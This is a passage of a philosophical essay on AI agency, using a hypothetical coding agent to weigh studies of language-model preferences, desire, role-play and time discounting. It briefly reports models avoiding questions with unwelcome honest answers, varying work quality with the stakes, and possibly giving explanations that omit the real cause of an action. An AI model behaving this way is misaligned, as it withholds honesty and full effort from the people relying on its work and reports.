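In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a model's inconsistencies are just noise around a single ranking. They had seven models, all small enough to run on modest hardware, compare 50 items of each of four kinds: jokes, people in a moral dilemma, cities by population and isotopes by half-life.

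If a model has one ranking and the same noise affects every item, a model that chooses *i* over *j* 70 per cent of the time and *j* over *k* 80 per cent of the time should choose *i* over *k* at least 80 per cent of the time, the higher of the two rates. The models broke this rule far more than noise could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

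Mazeika and colleagues' formula can accommodate some of these violations, because it lets the noise differ from one outcome to another, but it can't accommodate the cycle. Under the formula, a model chooses *x* more than half the time only if *x* has the higher average utility, so a cycle would require an outcome to have a higher average utility than itself.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains a "parliament of thoughts", meaning several consistent rankings, and that a different one may govern each answer. This is Condorcet's voting paradox inside a single system, and it would make sense for a model that learned from millions of authors who disagreed. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. But some models also needed several rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order, so at least some of the rankings must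 be different ways of guessing rather than different values.

### Making the model do what it chose

A model can say which of two tasks is better without having to do either. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models choose a task and then start work on it. In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. When the lengths were the same for tedious and creative jobs, most models were more likely to choose the shorter version of tedious jobs, such as alphabetizing words, than of creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

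In another experiment the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven, by the researchers' estimate. More capable models produced fewer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. When the researchers left out models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed, this trend weakened somewhat for questions and almost vanished for office tasks.

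So the model behind Lina's agent is probably close to a rational agent as long as the options come in a fixed form. An economist could account for the remaining shifts by treating each wording as a new option, but the description would then rule out very little, as with the worm's odours. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to an agent that writes out its reasoning before it acts. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested was averse to risk, but it measured each model's immediate choice and left open whether the preference survives deliberation.

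### Does the agent want to fix the report?

Lina could predict much of what the agent does by assuming that it wants the report to be right and believes that late returns are causing the trouble. Dennett would require little more than this to say that the agent has beliefs and desires. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply a similar view, interpretationism, to ChatGPT. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them explains its behaviour well.

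Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider the rival view that a language model is more like a printing press, which passes on what people mean but means nothing itself. They defend this view up to a point, since a new sentence can inherit its meaning from the human writing it derives from. New names are harder for this view to explain. Suppose Lina's agent starts calling the double-counted records "ghost rentals" and uses the phrase correctly from then on. The name can't inherit its reference from earlier human use, because nobody had used it for those records before. An interpretationist can say that the agent intended to refer to those records.

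Realists want evidence of inner states with the right content. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions in each of the main philosophical theories of representation. They treat stable dispositions to act as a separate requirement, and find the evidence that the models have them inconclusive.

Some of the evidence comes from probes, which are simple formulas that researchers fit to a network's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues found that probes could predict a model's utilities from this activity, and more accurately in larger models. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it. Neuroscientists face the same problem when a neuron's activity accompanies a choice but may not cause it.

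### Testing for desire

Heyes and Dickinson's two criteria for rats suggest more direct tests. To test for belief, Lina could leave a note in the folder saying that the report command now emails every customer. If the agent reads the note and counts the rentals another way, its behaviour depends on what it has learned about the command's effects.

To test for desire, an experimenter has to change the value of the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did something close to this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They worked out each model's ranking of outcomes, such as policies or the number of lives saved in different countries. The rankings predicted about 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would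 fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models producing the work were urged to try hard, their work won 76.8 per cent of the time, so they were able to do better. They also did somewhat worse work when winning would fund something harmful.

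A rat that no longer wants its pellets presses the lever less, but these models worked equally well for outcomes they had ranked high and low. This is good evidence that choosing an outcome in a questionnaire is not the same as wanting it. Similarly, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences from questionnaires did not consistently account for how models played strategic games. But a conscientious translator would also work equally well whichever charity received the prize, so the models' equal performance leaves open whether a model wants to do its task well, which is the desire that matters most for Lina's agent.

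### Butlin's and Dung's criteria

Butlin holds that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained only by supervised learning are not. In supervised learning, a system sees inputs paired with correct outputs and learns to reproduce the outputs. In reinforcement learning, it receives rewards over a series of interactions, so it can learn to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value.

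By this criterion, a model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, however purposeful its output looks. A model that has also practised long programming tasks, with a reward only if the finished program works, has a much better claim to being one. Opening a file brings no reward by itself, so the model learns to do it because it helps later. Similarly, Wong says that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests it has goals of its own in some sense. Wong adds that researchers remain doubtful partly because they can't yet explain how this training produces the model's abilities.

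In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung prefers a profile with five dimensions. Two of them, autonomy and efficacy, separate Lina's agent from a bare language model. A system is minimally autonomous if it can start acting without being asked, and efficacious if it affects the world without somebody else carrying out its suggestions. Dung notes that ChatGPT waits for a prompt and that a model that outputs only text can't intervene in the world. Lina's agent also waits for a prompt, but then it edits her files itself.

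The other three dimensions are goal-directedness, planning and intentionality. The agent does well on the first two, since it keeps working towards a correct total and takes steps that are useful only because of later ones. Dung's standard for intentionality is higher. A system would count as an intentional agent if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. Lina's agent writes down reasons and often changes course after criticising them, but it is harder to know whether those reasons caused the edit. Ruth had two good reasons to enter the marathon and acted on only one. Similarly, the agent could give a plausible explanation that leaves out the real cause of the edit.

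Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose a numerical measure of agency called empowerment, which is how much a system's choice of action can determine what it observes next. If Lina's agent had four commands and each reliably produced a different result, its empowerment would be log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but it would be zero if all four produced the same error message. Empowerment is a useful measure of control, but it doesn't show what the agent's goal is, since Lina could raise it by adding tools without changing that goal.

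### Role-play, stakes and borrowed goals

A language model can continue a text in the voice of a pirate, a nurse or a helpful programmer. So one objection is that Lina's agent is only playing someone who wants to fix the report. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) lends this some support. It describes a probe, fitted to Google's Gemma-3-27B, that predicted which tasks the model would choose. The probe normally scored harmful tasks lower than harmless ones, but the order reversed when the model was playing an evil character.

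Given that finding, the model seems to have an internal measure of how attractive a task is, as a realist would hope, but the measure changes with the active character. If there are desires here, they may belong to the character and last only as long as it does. This objection is weaker than it seems, though, because an agent playing a programmer actually repairs the report, whereas an actor playing a surgeon doesn't cure anyone. Whatever guides the agent's edits towards the right total functions much like a desire, even if another prompt would have produced a different character.

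Another objection is that the agent has nothing at stake, since it is no worse off if the report stays wrong. But people want things that will never benefit them. Ruth ran partly to help a hospice that had already done all it could for her father. Having something at stake matters much more to the organism concept of agency than to the intentional one.

The goal also came from Lina. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. Wilson and colleagues say, more cautiously, that an action on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous. The cautious version is easier to accept, because an accountant who corrects a client's books acts intentionally even though the client set the goal.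 Also, nobody programmed the aim of fixing this particular report into the agent, and it formed its smaller aims, such as checking late returns, by itself.

Wang and colleagues also gave each model up to ten rounds of "free time" with no set task and with tools for running commands and searching the web, though the invitation to use this time was itself a prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The researchers think many such preferences emerged unintentionally, since a dislike of tedious work is no use to a company selling an assistant. They couldn't test where the preferences came from because they had no access to the models as they were before the later stages of training.

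In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system. Lina's case partly supports their view, because she chose the goal, the company that trained the model shaped how it works, and the agent found the fault. We can still distinguish their contributions, and the agent did most of the reasoning about how to achieve the goal.

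A realist can reasonably be undecided about Lina's agent. It uses new information flexibly and changes its methods to pursue a goal, which is more than the worm has shown. But the preferences that researchers have measured most carefully don't motivate its work the way a rat's desire for food motivates it to press a lever.

### Could software maintain itself?

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) think that only cells can have even minimal agency, and that any agency a machine appears to have belongs to the people who made it. One of their reasons is that a machine can't maintain itself, reproduce, or make the material it consists of. Lina's agent runs on chips that a factory built and electricity that somebody else pays for, and fixing the report doesn't renew either.

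They also argue that life depends on its particular materials. The same software can run on different computers, and a hammer can be steel or wood, but nobody can separate what a cell does from the proteins and membranes that do it. Organisms also have a history, since each one comes from an earlier organism. Finally, Soto and Sonnenschein ask who would judge whether an artificial agent had succeeded. If its maker would, the standard of success comes from outside the agent, as it does for a thermostat.

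Soto and Sonnenschein draw on Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which does not support all of this. It requires processes that sustain one another, but not proteins, ancestors or life. Wong accordingly describes the approach as requiring a living or "life-like" system. The arguments from materials and history therefore need separate support, and the argument from history would implausibly imply that a bacterium assembled in a laboratory is not an agent.

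Lina's agent doesn't meet even the more permissive definition. Its rounds depend on one another, because each adds text that the next one uses, but they lead towards finishing the job, and then the process stops. An agent that earned money from such jobs, used it to rent computers and changed its work when the money ran low would come closer. It would still depend on people to make the chips, but the charity's committee also depends on other people to produce its members. Whether such a system would be an agent in this sense depends on how much of itself it has to produce, and the definition gives no exact amount.

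### The pursuit of distant consequences

One reader of Okasha's article on the four concepts asked whether any of them captures the pursuit of distant consequences, as when someone plants an oak for her grandchildren or a company spends ten years developing a drug.

None of the four concepts requires an agent to look far ahead. A thermostat senses and responds without looking ahead. A utility function can rank outcomes a century away or give them no weight. Intentional agents can look months ahead, as Ruth's marathon plan shows, but a man who drinks a can of paint on a whim also acts intentionally. A bacterium keeps itself alive by comparing current conditions with those of the previous few seconds. Behaviour can also have distant benefits without the agent looking ahead. A young squirrel that buries nuts in autumn will eat them in winter, even if it has never seen a winter and expects nothing.

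To pursue a distant consequence, an agent has to give the later outcome some weight and choose its present steps because they lead there. Mazeika and colleagues studied how models weigh the future by offering them 1,000 dollars now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which an amount *A* after *t* months is worth

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kt*)

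where *k* sets how quickly value falls. This curve gives more weight to the far future than an exponential one that starts out equally steep, but it can also make plans unstable. If *k* is 0.1, then 1,500 dollars in a year is worth about 682 dollars now, so the chooser takes 1,000 dollars today. Put both payments five years further off and they are worth about 183 and 143 dollars, so the chooser prefers to wait. When the five years are up, it changes its mind.

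Such answers can also depend on the order in which the options are presented. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between short-term and long-term options, and checked whether swapping the order changed the answer. In the Claude models, order had the greatest effect for periods of 20 to 50 years. A preference about the distant future can hardly guide a long plan if it reverses when the options are swapped.

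There is better evidence that models value things as means. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result, for example with a 70 per cent chance instead of 20. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting points tended to match their likely results. The match disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, so the models seem to have relied on learned information about cause and effect.

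Lina's agent does this in practice whenever it opens a file because the contents might reveal the fault. Dung scores systems higher the further ahead they can plan, and on that scale the agent far exceeds the thermostat, the bacterium and probably the rat. Ruth, however, keeps her intention to run in May while she sleeps, whereas if Lina closes the session halfway through the repair, nothing in the model's weights records that the report is still wrong. The agent can resume the goal the next morning only if the surrounding program has saved it or Lina asks again.
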